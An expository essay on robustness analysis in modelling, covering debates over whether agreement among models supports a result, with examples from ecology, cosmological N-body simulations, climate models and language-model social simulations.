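Someone who assumed mechanism A would predict X and Y with equal confidence. If B is the actual mechanism, X still has a probability of 0.9, but Y has only 0.1. X is the safer prediction because being wrong about which of the three mechanisms operates doesn't change its probability. For the same reason, observing X would not favour A over B or C.

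People who disagree about how likely mechanisms A, B and C are can still agree about X. As long as the probabilities they give the three mechanisms add up to 1, the probability of X is 0.9, while the probability of Y can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. This is useful because the probabilities of mechanisms are often little better than guesses.

The values of 0.9 need more care. P(X | A) is the probability that the target system shows X if A operates there. As with the ecologist's 96 percent, the share of simulation runs that show X can't simply be used as this probability. The model must also represent A well enough.

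A robust result isn't always the most probable one. An effect that is certain under A and B and has a probability of 0.6 under C has an overall probability of 0.92, slightly higher than X's, but its probability depends more on which mechanism is correct. An effect with a probability of 0.2 under every mechanism is as insensitive to the mechanism as X is, but it probably won't happen.

The sum also shows how much a new test can add. A modeller who has tested X only under A and B can be sure only that X has a probability of at least 0.72, because C might never produce X. Testing C and finding a probability of 0.9 there raises this minimum to 0.9. Dividing A into fifty variants and finding 0.9 in every one would not raise it, because the variants would share A's probability of 0.5. Houkes and colleagues make a similar point about modelling frameworks, seeing "no strength in numbers" as such.

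Finally, the formula assumes that only one candidate operates. If A and B can operate together, their combination is another candidate and needs its own test. For example, if a stairwell light is off and has a switch at each end of the stairs, flipping either switch alone turns it on, but flipping both leaves it off.

### Whether the true mechanism is on the list

The claim that the list includes the true mechanism, or something relevantly like it, has attracted the most criticism. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that if we know one of the models is true, and all of them imply R, then R is true. But the models' agreement doesn't establish R if we know they are all false, or if we don't know whether any of them is true.

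Ecologists and economists usually work with models that are all false if taken literally. False assumptions can agree on a false conclusion. If spiders were insects they would have antennae, and the same is true if they were crustaceans, but spiders have none. Both assumptions also imply, correctly, that spiders have jointed legs, because insects, crustaceans and spiders are all arthropods, and all arthropods have jointed legs. So models that are all false can still be a good guide to a result if they resemble the target system in whatever produces it, but we can't tell from their agreement alone whether they do.

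Houkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Schelling's model in which agents look beyond the adjacent squares when they judge a neighbourhood. Suppose a result appears at every possible range of vision. We could reasonably expect it in a real city if residents there choose homes roughly as the agents do and only their range of vision is unknown. But if landlords and lenders largely decide who lives where, the model is wrong at every range of vision, and the agreement across ranges is no reason to expect the result.

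The philosopher James Woodward raised a more general difficulty, which is that the list of models is never complete. In the example, let q be the probability that some mechanism other than A, B or C operates. Then

P(X) = 0.9(1 − q) + q × P(X | unlisted mechanism)

and nobody knows the last term. If q is 0.3, the probability of X lies between 0.63 and 0.93. The probability of Y lies between 0.35 and 0.65. The unlisted mechanism adds the same 30 points of uncertainty to both. Agreement among A, B and C protects a prediction from a wrong choice among the three, but does nothing to protect it from a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

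This objection limits the argument without refuting it. If q is small, X is still likely to hold. But q is hard to estimate, and a modeller who has just worked through every mechanism that came to mind will probably set it too low.

Modellers can reduce q by describing the candidates more broadly. For example, Räz's proof of the Volterra principle covers a whole class of feeding curves. An ecologist can apply the proof without knowing the exact feeding curve, but needs evidence that the real populations meet its conditions.

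### Treating models as independent witnesses

Another argument for trusting robust results is that independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake by coincidence. If several witnesses who have never met give the same account, for example, it is probably true. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, applied this idea to many kinds of scientific evidence, including models.

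Wimsatt used simple probability to show why it helps to have several routes to a conclusion. Suppose a derivation has ten steps, and each step, whether choosing an assumption or applying a rule, has a 5 percent chance of error. The probability that all ten steps are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. With three separate derivations of this kind, the probability that all three contain an error is 0.4^3, or about 6 percent, so the probability that at least one is sound is about 94 percent.

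The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. Wimsatt himself warned that wrongly presuming independence leads to "illusory robustness". His main example was group selection, the process by which some groups of organisms survive or multiply better than others and so change how a species evolves. By the late 1970s biologists had published a series of mathematical models of it. Group selection was possible in all of them, but nearly all predicted that it would seldom matter, because it had significant effects only at extreme parameter values.

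The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles. Under a wide range of conditions, it overcame opposing individual selection. Wade went back to twelve of the models and found five simplifying assumptions. Each model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The assumptions were all unrealistic, and each one separately made group selection look weaker. One, in effect, let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced new groups, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more.

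The biologists who built these models included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so a shared wish for the result can't explain the agreement. Wimsatt blamed common habits of simplification, especially thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals. The case illustrates that a large number of models, even from builders with varied opinions, is weak evidence of independence. The laboratory experiments on beetles showed that the models were a poor guide to when group selection could be strong, though they can't show how often it matters in nature.

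Orzack and Sober's more basic objection was that competing models can't be logically independent, because if one is true the others must be false. This doesn't affect the sum over A, B and C, which requires the candidates to exclude one another. But anyone who treats models as separate sources of evidence has to explain in what other sense they are independent. Bycroft (2010) says in *Going Outside the Model* that the replies to Orzack and Sober mostly missed this point and dealt with the role of data instead.

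Building the models on different assumptions is not enough. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that lines of evidence that depend on different materials, assumptions or theories can together support a hypothesis less than they do individually. (The philosopher Jonah Schupbach has proposed an account of diversity based on explanation instead of probabilistic independence.)

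Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, doubts that models are like witnesses. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the person being weighed should believe it. The scales are unlikely to all be faulty in the same way, whereas a weight of 300 pounds would explain the agreement because it causes each reading. A model's output has no such causal connection with the world. If a poison does increase an insect pest, the increase doesn't cause the Volterra equations to predict it. The truth of the result therefore doesn't explain why the models agree, unless there is another reason to think they represent the target system well.

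Sometimes there is such a reason. Modellers may have built their models from measurements of the real system, or tested them successfully on other predictions. But then those measurements and tests provide much of the support for the result that was supposed to come from the models' agreement.

### Robust theorems and what supports them

Weisberg's defence of robustness analysis requires less of the models. On his account, a modeller first checks whether several models share a result, then looks for their common core and states the robust theorem that links this core to the result. Finally, the modeller finds out under what conditions the link fails.

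In Weisberg's view, robustness analysis only identifies the theorem. Its confirmation comes from what he calls "low-level confirmation", the evidence that justifies using a modelling framework, such as evidence that equations of this type can represent growing and shrinking populations. Harris finds the notion too unclear to support much. It is certainly very general, since ecologists can have good grounds for using differential equations without having any for a particular claim about poison.

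A robust theorem is also conditional, so believing it is not the same as expecting the result. If C is the statement that the common core holds in the target system, then

P(R) ≥ P(C) × P(R | C)

An ecologist might be 95 percent sure of R if the core holds, but only 50 percent sure that the core holds in a particular field. The theorem then guarantees only that R has a probability of at least 47.5 percent. R is more likely than that only if something other than the core might also produce it.

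Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) defend robustness analysis in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* by distinguishing a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causal mechanism, from its tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when modellers replace the tractability assumptions and keep the substantial ones, there is less reason to think it is an artefact of the mathematics.

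Their main example is the result in economics that industry concentrates in certain regions when economies of scale are high, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. The result holds under Krugman's "iceberg" assumption about transport, and also when transport costs rise linearly with distance. Both versions realistically assume that greater distance costs more, but their false assumptions differ. Since each version produces the result without the other's false assumption, neither false assumption can be necessary for it.

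### Simplifications that nobody has replaced

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) objected that modellers always leave some false assumptions in place. For example, Henry Horn's model of how one kind of forest succeeds another assumes that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. Horn showed that his result didn't depend on this assumption, but didn't do the same for the model's other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argued that as long as one false assumption remains, the result might depend on it, so the common core can't specify a causal mechanism.

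Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that no model could ever pass such a test. They compare the demand to saying that a model with a slightly wrong gravitational constant doesn't represent gravity. This is a fair answer to the claim that every false assumption disqualifies a model, but it doesn't remove the narrower worry about untested simplifications. A small error in a constant usually has a small and predictable effect, whereas the effect of an untested simplification may be unknown. In Levins's logistic equation, for example, leaving out predators reversed the effect of a high growth rate.

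A theorem about auctions shows the difference between harmless and harmful assumptions. Roughly, the theorem is that under certain conditions different types of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue. It still holds when many of its assumptions are changed, but it fails if the bidders' valuations depend on one another, as when several companies bid for the same oil field and each would learn something from the others' estimates. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova present it as a counterexample to the value of robustness. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that testing showed exactly which assumption the theorem depends on, so anyone who knows that the assumption is false in a given auction knows not to rely on the theorem there.

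Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also suspect that modellers choose alternative assumptions that preserve a favourite theorem. Kuorikoski and colleagues think competition counteracts this, because researchers have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile. The cases of Axelrod's norms and Zollman's networks partly support them. Other researchers did find the weaknesses, but only after nearly twenty years for Axelrod and about ten for Zollman, and people could cite the original results in the meantime.

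### More confidence is not the same as high confidence

In 2010 Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni also tried to specify the kind of independence their argument needs. They proposed that if two models use different tractability assumptions, and we already know that the result R is correct, then learning that one model gives R should not change how strongly we expect the other to give it.

Harris replies that this can't be right for models with a common core. Someone who knows only that poison increases pests in real fields has little reason to expect either of two predator-prey models to show the same effect. If the first model does, the second becomes much more likely to show it too, because it has the same core. Bathroom scales are different because we expect a working scale to show the correct weight even before we read any of the others.

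Harris then considers a more favourable case, in which we know from the start that R depends on the core in the real world. Even then, the models' results are not independent. Most models share some simplifications besides the core, so success with one affects what we expect of the next. Results from models that share no simplifications are not independent either. Suppose that at most one of two feeding curves adequately describes real predators. If the model with the first curve gives the result, this favours the first curve and counts against the second, so we should expect the result a little less from the second model.

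*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, concedes that the 2010 condition fails but denies that the defence needs it. It argues that if one model's success makes us more confident that the next will succeed because they share a core, we are already treating the core as a likely source of the result. It also distinguishes an increase in confidence from a high level of confidence.

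Suppose an economist thinks that exactly one feature of a model is responsible for the concentration of industry, and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the core, 0.3 to the iceberg assumption, and 0.3 to some other simplification that all the models share. If the result survives the change to straight-line transport costs, the iceberg assumption is ruled out. The probability of the core rises to 0.4/0.7, or 57 percent, and that of the shared simplification rises to 43 percent. The economist now has more reason to think the core is responsible, but should still not be very confident of it.

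The gain depends on how likely the replaced assumption seemed to be responsible for the result. If the economist had given the iceberg assumption only a 1 percent chance of being responsible, ruling it out would have raised the core's probability from 40 percent to just over 40 percent. According to the reply, high confidence requires every assumption in the family of models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to the result, which is often unachievable.

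This distinction resolves much of the dispute. But the economist's 57 percent is the probability that the core is responsible for the result in the models. Harris pointed out that "R depends on C" can be a claim about the models or about the actual world, and that inferring one from the other needs separate justification. The reply agrees that the increase in probability applies to the claim about the models. To conclude that the core causes concentration in real economies, we need evidence that the core is true there.

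### Where evidence about the world comes in

McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) question how a purely mathematical discovery can change a probability. They argue that whether a set of assumptions implies R is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it, and being told would not change any of that reasoner's probabilities. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that modellers aren't perfect reasoners, so they have to run the models and do the algebra. He proposes two rules. Confidence that an assumption is needed for the result should rise when a new combination that includes the assumption produces the result, and should fall, possibly to zero, when a combination without the assumption does.

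Lehtinen calls the gain non-empirical, and agrees with Orzack and Sober that robustness doesn't strengthen the direct evidence for a result. The Adriatic fishery statistics are equally good evidence about predatory fish whether one model predicts the shift or twenty do. Robustness can help indirectly, though. As Lehtinen explained in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, real models have many results, and some may have evidence of their own. Observations that support one of these results can also lend some support to an untested result that depends on the same core. Robustness tests strengthen this connection by showing that the untested result doesn't depend on certain false simplifications.

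The philosopher James Justus examined an argument of this kind about climate models and pointed out that the models themselves can't be evidence for their common core. Each model implies the core only because its builders put it there. The models also contradict one another, so the probability that they are all true is zero, and it makes no sense to ask how likely the core would be if they were. Harris suggests treating the models' results as the evidence instead, but adds that a result can support the core only if it matches observations of the target system.

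The two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their articles suggest. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova write that a set of false beliefs is no reason to accept what they imply. Kuorikoski and colleagues quote the remark with approval and say that robustness analysis makes sense only when the substantial assumptions are "at least reasonably realistic". Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that robustness alone doesn't show that a result is true of the world.

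Support for a prediction must therefore come from evidence that the common core holds in the target system, or that the set of models includes one close enough to that system. For a robust theorem, replacing simplifications can raise P(R | C), the probability of the result if the core holds, but only evidence from the target system can raise P(C), the probability that the core holds. If an ecologist is 95 percent sure of the result given the core, but only 50 percent sure of the core, further tests of the model can raise the guaranteed probability of the result by at most 2.5 percentage points. Field evidence that raised confidence in the core to 80 percent would raise it by 28.5 points.

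## Agreement caused by a shared error, and how to rule it out

Cosmologists can detect the gravity of dark matter, which makes up most of the matter in the universe, but not its particles. They therefore depend on simulations to learn what a theory about it implies. Different simulation programs agree on several results, but they also share numerical methods, so the agreement could come from the methods instead of the physics.

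These programs, known as N-body simulations, represent dark matter by a limited number of heavy particles and move them step by step under their mutual gravity. Two heavy particles that passed very close together would fly apart far too fast, so the program weakens gravity below a chosen distance, the softening length. Neither the number of particles nor the softening length corresponds to anything in the target system. Cosmologists therefore run convergence studies, in which they vary both, and usually trust a result once finer settings no longer change it.

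### The dense centres of haloes

Dark matter gathers in large clumps called haloes, and galaxies form inside them. In simulations, the density of a halo keeps rising towards its centre, roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the distance from the centre. Astronomers call this steep rise a cusp. Observations of many small galaxies suggest a core instead, a central region where the density is nearly even. The mismatch could mean that the standard theory of dark matter is wrong, or that the simulations are. (Researchers also dispute whether ordinary matter, such as gas driven out by exploding stars, could turn a cusp into a core.)

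Baushev, del Valle and colleagues (2016), in *Cusps in the center of galaxies*, tested the simulations on the Hernquist model, a halo whose correct behaviour theorists know exactly. It has the same 1/r cusp and should never change. Each particle should keep its energy and angular momentum, and therefore its greatest distance from the centre. The researchers set up the halo with a million particles, ran it in Gadget-3, a widely used program, and recorded the particles' positions and velocities about every 30 million years.

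The density profile stayed close to the correct one for a long time, so the run would have passed a standard convergence study, but the particles' orbits changed a great deal. Between one record and the next, about 20,000 particles that should have stayed inside the radius enclosing a quarter of the halo's mass moved to orbits reaching beyond it, and about as many moved the other way. The density held steady because these two flows cancelled. The 20,000 were 8 percent of the particles inside the radius, so newcomers could have replaced every particle inside it in a twentieth of the run.

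The simulated particles exchanged energy as if they were colliding. This shouldn't happen in real dark matter, whose particles are thought to pass through one another almost without colliding. The equations for a system that exchanges energy this way have a stable solution close to the 1/r cusp, so any program with a similar algorithm might drift towards the same profile and stay there. Baushev and colleagues suggest that this could explain why different programs agree, and why simulated haloes resemble one another more than real ones do. If so, the usual convergence studies wouldn't reveal the error, because the error itself makes the profile stable.

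Their halo had a cusp from the beginning, though. The test showed that numerical errors are large enough to maintain a cusp, and perhaps to create one, but not that they created the cusps in cosmological simulations, where haloes form from nearly uniform matter.

Two years later, Baushev and Pilipenko (2018), in *The central cusps in dark matter halos*, changed the method of calculating gravity. Gadget uses a tree algorithm, which groups distant particles and treats each group as a single object. They ran a halo of 100,000 particles in an earlier version of Gadget and in a program that adds up the pull of every particle on every other. The direct method is far slower because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of particles. In long Gadget runs, the centre of the halo eventually flattens, and cosmologists had taken this as the first sign of false collisions. By comparing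 the runs, Baushev and Pilipenko traced the flattening to the tree algorithm, which undermines the usual rule for how long a run can be trusted. They also concluded that the cusps in cosmological simulations are very probably numerical, a much stronger claim than tests on an isolated halo can support.

Simulations that use other methods count against that conclusion. In *Phase-space simulations of prompt cusps*, Ondaro-Mallea, Angulo and colleagues (2023) simulated the formation of the first and smallest haloes. They treated dark matter as a continuous sheet that gravity stretches and folds, which avoids the false clumps that form when separate particles stand in for smooth matter. A cusp still formed, steeper than usual, with density proportional to r^(−1.5). The check is only partial, because the sheet inside a halo soon becomes too folded to follow and the program switches to particles.

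*Inner cusps of the first dark matter haloes* (Delos and White, 2022) cites simulations by Colombi (2021) that solved the equations for collisionless matter directly. These produced cusps at least as steep as the N-body ones, so the cusps can't be entirely an artefact of N-body methods. Both studies concern the cusps of the first haloes, not the gentler 1/r cusps of large haloes today, but they make it harder to believe that cusps appear only because of false collisions between heavy particles.

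### Two convergent results that contradict each other

Another disputed result concerns subhaloes, which are small haloes that have fallen into larger ones. The larger halo's tidal forces strip matter from them, and in modern simulations about 65 percent of the subhaloes that fell in roughly eight billion years ago have since disappeared. The number of survivors seemed to have converged, because it changed little with finer resolution for subhaloes with more than 50 to 100 particles.

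van den Bosch and Ogiya (2018), in *Dark Matter Substructure in Numerical Simulations*, reduced the problem to a single subhalo orbiting in a fixed gravitational field. As the philosopher Gueguen, in *On Robustness in Cosmological Simulations*, explains, a circular orbit with no neighbours leaves only two things that could destroy the subhalo: the tidal forces and the numerical settings. They placed it at a tenth of the larger halo's radius, where the big simulations typically lose their subhaloes.

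An influential 2003 convergence study had recommended how to choose the softening length for a given number of particles. When the simulations followed this recommendation, the subhalo dissolved after five to eight billion years, and increasing the number of particles hardly changed the average result. With ten million particles and a much shorter softening length, the subhalo kept a large part of its mass for 13 billion years, and this result had also converged. van den Bosch and Ogiya concluded that most of the disruption in simulations is numerical.

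Gueguen argues that convergence gives equally good reasons to accept either result. She adds that astrophysicists have little else to go on, because they have no exact solution to compare with, and a match with real galaxies is weak evidence if the modellers chose their settings to improve it. There is still a physical reason to prefer the second result, independent of convergence. A shorter softening length is closer to real gravity, provided there are enough particles to keep random noise under control.

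Cosmologists still disagree about how much artificial disruption matters in practice. He, Han and Li (2024), in *Why artificial disruption is not a concern for current cosmological simulations*, traced 3,095 subhaloes in detailed simulations of haloes like the Milky Way's. Of those that had fallen straight into the main halo, 83 percent survived, compared with 28 percent of those that had first fallen into another halo. Many of the lost subhaloes had merged early with a halo not much bigger than themselves, and further tests suggested that their rapid loss of mass was physical. These mergers were very different from the situation of the isolated subhalo of 2018. He, Han and Li conclude that artificial disruption is not a main concern for subhaloes with more than 300 particles.

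Chiang, van den Bosch and Schive (2025), in *Universal numerical convergence criteria for subhalo tidal evolution*, are less confident. The tidal radius of a subhalo is roughly the distance from its centre beyond which the larger halo pulls matter away. They found that the simulated mass loss is unreliable unless this radius always spans at least 20 softening lengths, or 20 cells in programs that calculate gravity on a grid. In one large simulation, about 40 percent of the subhaloes with more than 200 particles failed this test, though failing it doesn't mean that a subhalo has dissolved. They also found that too few particles can make a subhalo survive when it should have dissolved, so the errors don't all go in one direction.

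### Ruling out one error at a time

Gueguen recommends "crucial" simulations, which test a numerical explanation of a result against a physical one, instead of relying on convergence. In the example of the single subhalo, if tidal forces were destroying it, its fate should have depended on the strength of those forces and hardly at all on the softening length. But the subhalo survived when the softening length was shortened.

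Smeenk and Gallagher (2020), in *Validating the Universe in a Box*, also hold that agreement among simulations is not sufficient. Agreement across every viable program would be persuasive, but existing collections of simulations cover only a small part of the possibilities. Errors may also cancel at the settings people use. Replacing one component at a time would help find such errors, but modellers often adjust the components together until the whole program works, so one can rarely be replaced without affecting the others.

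Their alternative is to list the possible sources of error and eliminate them one by one. One way is to run the program on a simplified problem that has an exact solution, as Baushev and colleagues did. The modeller then has to argue that the differences between the simplified problem and the real one don't matter. That argument can be the hardest part, as the dispute about subhaloes shows. Simulating an isolated subhalo makes the effect of the softening length easy to see, but it leaves out the early mergers that He and colleagues think cause most of the losses.

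### When another agreeing result counts

Both proposals fit a more general account of why only some agreement is informative. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) argues that agreement from a new way of obtaining a result is informative if the hypothesis under test predicts that the result will appear again, while a still-plausible rival explanation predicts that it won't.

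His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. The cause might have been currents, evaporation, the unusual shape of that pollen or some vital force in living matter. Brown and later researchers tried other pollens, materials and liquids, and the motion persisted. It appeared even in powdered rock, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin could cite a long series of such experiments to support Einstein's explanation that invisible molecules of the liquid were pushing the grains about.

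Schupbach states the conditions with a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains evidence E:

ε(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | ¬E)]

Here ¬E means that E is false. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when H makes E more likely. Let H′ be the rival explanation, and let R_n mean that the nth method gives the result. A new method then adds support for H under five conditions:

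- *Past detections.* Earlier methods have already given the result. Together these detections are E, which stands for R_1 & R_2 & … & R_(n−1).
- *Success.* Both H and H′ explain the earlier detections: ε(E, H) > 0 and ε(E, H′) > 0.
- *Competition.* Either H and H′ can't both be true, so that P(H & H′) = 0, or H explains nothing more about E once we accept H′, so that ε(E, H | H′) ≤ 0.
- *Discrimination.* Given E, H strongly explains getting the result by the new method, and H′ strongly explains not getting it: ε(R_n, H | E) ≈ 1 and ε(¬R_n, H′ | E) ≈ 1.
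- *New detection.* The new method does give the result, so we learn R_n.

Suppose that after the experiments with pollen, a scientist gives the molecular explanation a probability of 0.3, a vital force 0.5 and all other explanations 0.2. For simplicity, assume that only one of them can be true. Powdered rock is certain to move if the molecular explanation is true, cannot move if the vital force explanation is true, and has a probability of 0.5 of moving otherwise. Once the scientist sees the powder move, the probability of the molecular explanation rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. If the scientist had instead seen another kind of pollen move, and this also had a probability of 0.5 under the other explanations, the probability of the molecular explanation would have risen only to 0.33, because pollen would also move if a vital force were the cause.

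The new method doesn't have to be very different from the old ones. Changing only the material in the water was enough, because the rival explanation depended on the material. By contrast, the standard convergence runs with subhaloes changed the number of particles by large factors but couldn't count against the numerical explanation, because they always kept a softening length at which it also predicted disruption.

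### Climate sensitivity above 2 °C

The philosopher Eric Winsberg (2018) applied Schupbach's account to climate models. His example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose a model gives a figure above 2 °C. The real figure may be above 2 °C, or the result may be an artefact of the model's grid, whose cells are typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide. The modeller can halve the cell width once or twice, running the model again each time. If the figure stays above 2 °C, the grid becomes a less likely explanation.

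Clouds are too small for the model's grid, so the model estimates their effects from conditions across a whole cell. The modeller can replace the scheme for doing this with a competing one. According to Winsberg, if the result persists, that helps rule out the possibility that it was an artefact of the first scheme.

Ryan O'Loughlin (2021) objects that real climate models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them seldom isolates one rival explanation. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account fails even in Winsberg's simplified example.

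Her objection starts from the point she made with the bathroom scales, that facts about the world don't cause a model's output. So the real sensitivity of the climate can't by itself explain why two models give a figure above 2 °C. The hypothesis must therefore also say that both models are adequate for finding out whether the sensitivity is above 2 °C, and that they are adequate for a reason and not by luck. For example, a model of a drug might assume that the liver breaks it down when the kidneys actually remove it, and still predict the correct amount in the blood. That success is a coincidence unless there is reason to think that the organ doesn't matter.

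The two cloud schemes make incompatible assumptions, which creates a dilemma. Someone who thinks the difference matters must believe that at most one of the models is adequate other than by luck, and so must give zero probability to the hypothesis that both are. Someone who thinks the difference doesn't matter can accept that hypothesis, but already expects both models to give the same answer, so no rival explanation predicts disagreement.

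### Two rooms of witnesses

Harris illustrates the two positions with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, and anyone else can only guess or lie. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. An investigator questions the people in one of the rooms, and they all name the same suspect.

In Room B, only the first answer is informative. Suppose there are five equally likely suspects and an even chance that the people in the room saw the murder. If they didn't see it, they all give the same randomly chosen name. The first answer raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 20 to 60 percent, and it stays at 60 percent however many others answer.

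In Room A, further agreement does strengthen the evidence against the suspect. Suppose ten people are in the room. Exactly one saw the murder and tells the truth, and the others guess independently at random. The first answer raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 20 to 28 percent, and each further answer that agrees adds another 8 points. The probability reaches 60 percent after five answers and 100 percent after ten, because one of the ten must be the witness. Yet Schupbach's account doesn't cover this case, because the hypothesis that the suspect is guilty and everyone who named him saw the murder is false from the start, since only one person saw it.

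A list of candidate mechanisms may omit the true one, just as Room A may not contain the witness. If there were an even chance that nobody in the room saw the murder, the probability that ten identical answers were correct would be 60 percent instead of 100.

Modellers often don't know whether a difference in assumptions matters. Harris argues that Schupbach's account can't help them either, because they are only unsure which of the two positions to hold, and the account fails in both. This step is less convincing, because a modeller who is unsure can give some probability to the hypothesis that the cloud scheme doesn't matter and both models are adequate, and some to the rival hypothesis that the result depends on the first scheme. The first hypothesis predicts agreement and the second predicts disagreement, as Schupbach requires. But agreement would also favour a third possibility, that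 both models contain the same error, and wouldn't distinguish this from the hypothesis that both are adequate.

Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, defends a more general view, that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis in the same way as agreement among experiments. For any two pieces of evidence,

P(E_1 & E_2 | H) / P(E_1 & E_2 | ¬H) = [S(E_1, E_2 | H) / S(E_1, E_2 | ¬H)] × [P(E_1 | H) / P(E_1 | ¬H)] × [P(E_2 | H) / P(E_2 | ¬H)]

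where S measures how strongly the two go together. It is 1 if they are independent and greater than 1 if either makes the other more likely. In Room B, each answer alone would multiply the odds of guilt by 6, but the first term on the right is 1/6, so the second answer adds nothing. In Room A, each answer alone multiplies the odds by about 1.56, and the first term is 0.93, so the second answer keeps most of its force.

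This formula applies to both rooms without requiring an explanation of why the witnesses agree. It works equally well for instruments and models. But using it requires estimating how likely the models would be to agree if the hypothesis were false, which is difficult when they may share errors.

### How far climate models are independent

Climate scientists often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. In a rough survey of six leading journals, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010, cited by Schupbach) found 118 articles since 1990 that did so.

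Counting models overstates the amount of separate evidence, because modelling centres borrow code from one another and some produce several versions of the same model. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors that 24 models made in simulating the climate of the twentieth century. The errors were so similar that the 24 models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. Models from different centres also shared similar errors.

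Even a good count of this kind may miss the differences that matter to the result. Harris points out that two models can be alike in most respects but treat clouds very differently, while two others differ widely in respects that hardly affect the result. The first pair may cover more of the relevant uncertainty, although a general measure of similarity would rate the second pair as more diverse.

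Philosophers disagree about what agreement among models shows. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker considers several arguments for trusting a prediction about future climate when models agree on it. One argument would work if it were very likely that at least one of the models was right. Parker sees no good reason to assume this, partly because the models weren't chosen to cover the full range of plausible ones. She concludes that the arguments don't show that such a prediction is likely to be true, or even that agreement should greatly increase confidence in it.

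Elisabeth Lloyd is more optimistic. In a 2010 article that Schupbach summarises, she points to 14 climate models that all include rising greenhouse gas concentrations as a key cause of warming, and infers that these gases cause warming in the real world. In *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015), she makes clear that the models must also reproduce observed warming and that their differing assumptions need support of their own.

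Parker and Lloyd are largely discussing different claims. Lloyd's is about the cause of warming that scientists have already measured, so we can test the models against observations. Parker is mainly concerned with future change, for which such observations don't yet exist. One can accept that greenhouse gases cause warming and still doubt that the models give a reliable figure for how much. Zelinka and colleagues (2020) found climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in 27 recent models, so even a sensitivity above 2 °C isn't common to all of them.

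### Simulated people run by language models

Some social scientists now use language models to decide what agents in a simulation do. They can test a result by changing the wording of the instructions, the agents' personas or the language model itself. But different personas don't guarantee different behaviour. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that such agents tend to act like one average person. In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as human players but chose the less popular ones much less often than they did. Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 recent studies and found that fewer than half measured how much the agents' behaviour varied, and that most of those found less variation than among people. Some results can hold even when agents behave this uniformly, and one simulation with language-model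 agents reproduced Schelling's segregation. Changing the language model is a weaker test than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, though not in social simulations. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

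## Why a robust result does not confirm the mechanism

Suppose a modeller finds that a simulated effect survives every reasonable change to the parameters, and field workers then observe the same effect in the target system. The modeller can have good grounds for claiming that the effect will occur but almost no grounds for claiming that the model's mechanism causes it there.

Let M be the mechanism and R the result. If the model represents M well enough and R appears throughout the plausible parameter range, then P(R | M), the probability of R if M operates, is high. But how strongly observing R supports M also depends on P(R | ¬M), the probability of R if something else operates. Varying M's parameters can't reveal this probability, because every run assumes M.

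### Observing X and observing Y

In the earlier example, mechanisms A, B and C had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Effect X had a probability of 0.9 under each, which made it a safe prediction. Effect Y had a probability of 0.9 under A but only 0.1 under B or C.

Bayes's rule gives the probability of A after someone observes one of these effects:

P(A | R) = P(A) × P(R | A) / P(R)

The overall probability P(R) was 0.9 for X and 0.5 for Y, so

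P(A | X) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.5

P(A | Y) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9

Observing X does not change the probabilities of the three mechanisms. Observing Y raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers B to 0.06 and C to 0.04. Looking for Y and not finding it would lower A to 0.1. The absence of X would be surprising, but equally so under all three mechanisms, so A would stay at 0.5.

Multiplying both sides of Bayes's rule by P(R) gives the exact trade-off between a safe prediction and an informative observation:

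P(A | R) × P(R) = P(A) × P(R | A)

For any effect with a probability of 0.9 under A, the right-hand side is 0.45. If B and C make the effect more likely, P(R) rises, so P(A | R) must fall in proportion.

| Probability of the effect under B and C | Probability of the effect before anyone looks | Probability of A after someone observes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
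| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

For any two mechanisms A and B, observing R multiplies the odds of A over B by P(R | A)/P(R | B). When R is about equally likely under both, this ratio is close to 1, and observing R does little to help anyone choose between them. This is true even if R is unlikely. An effect with a probability of 0.2 under every mechanism would also leave the probability of A at 0.5.

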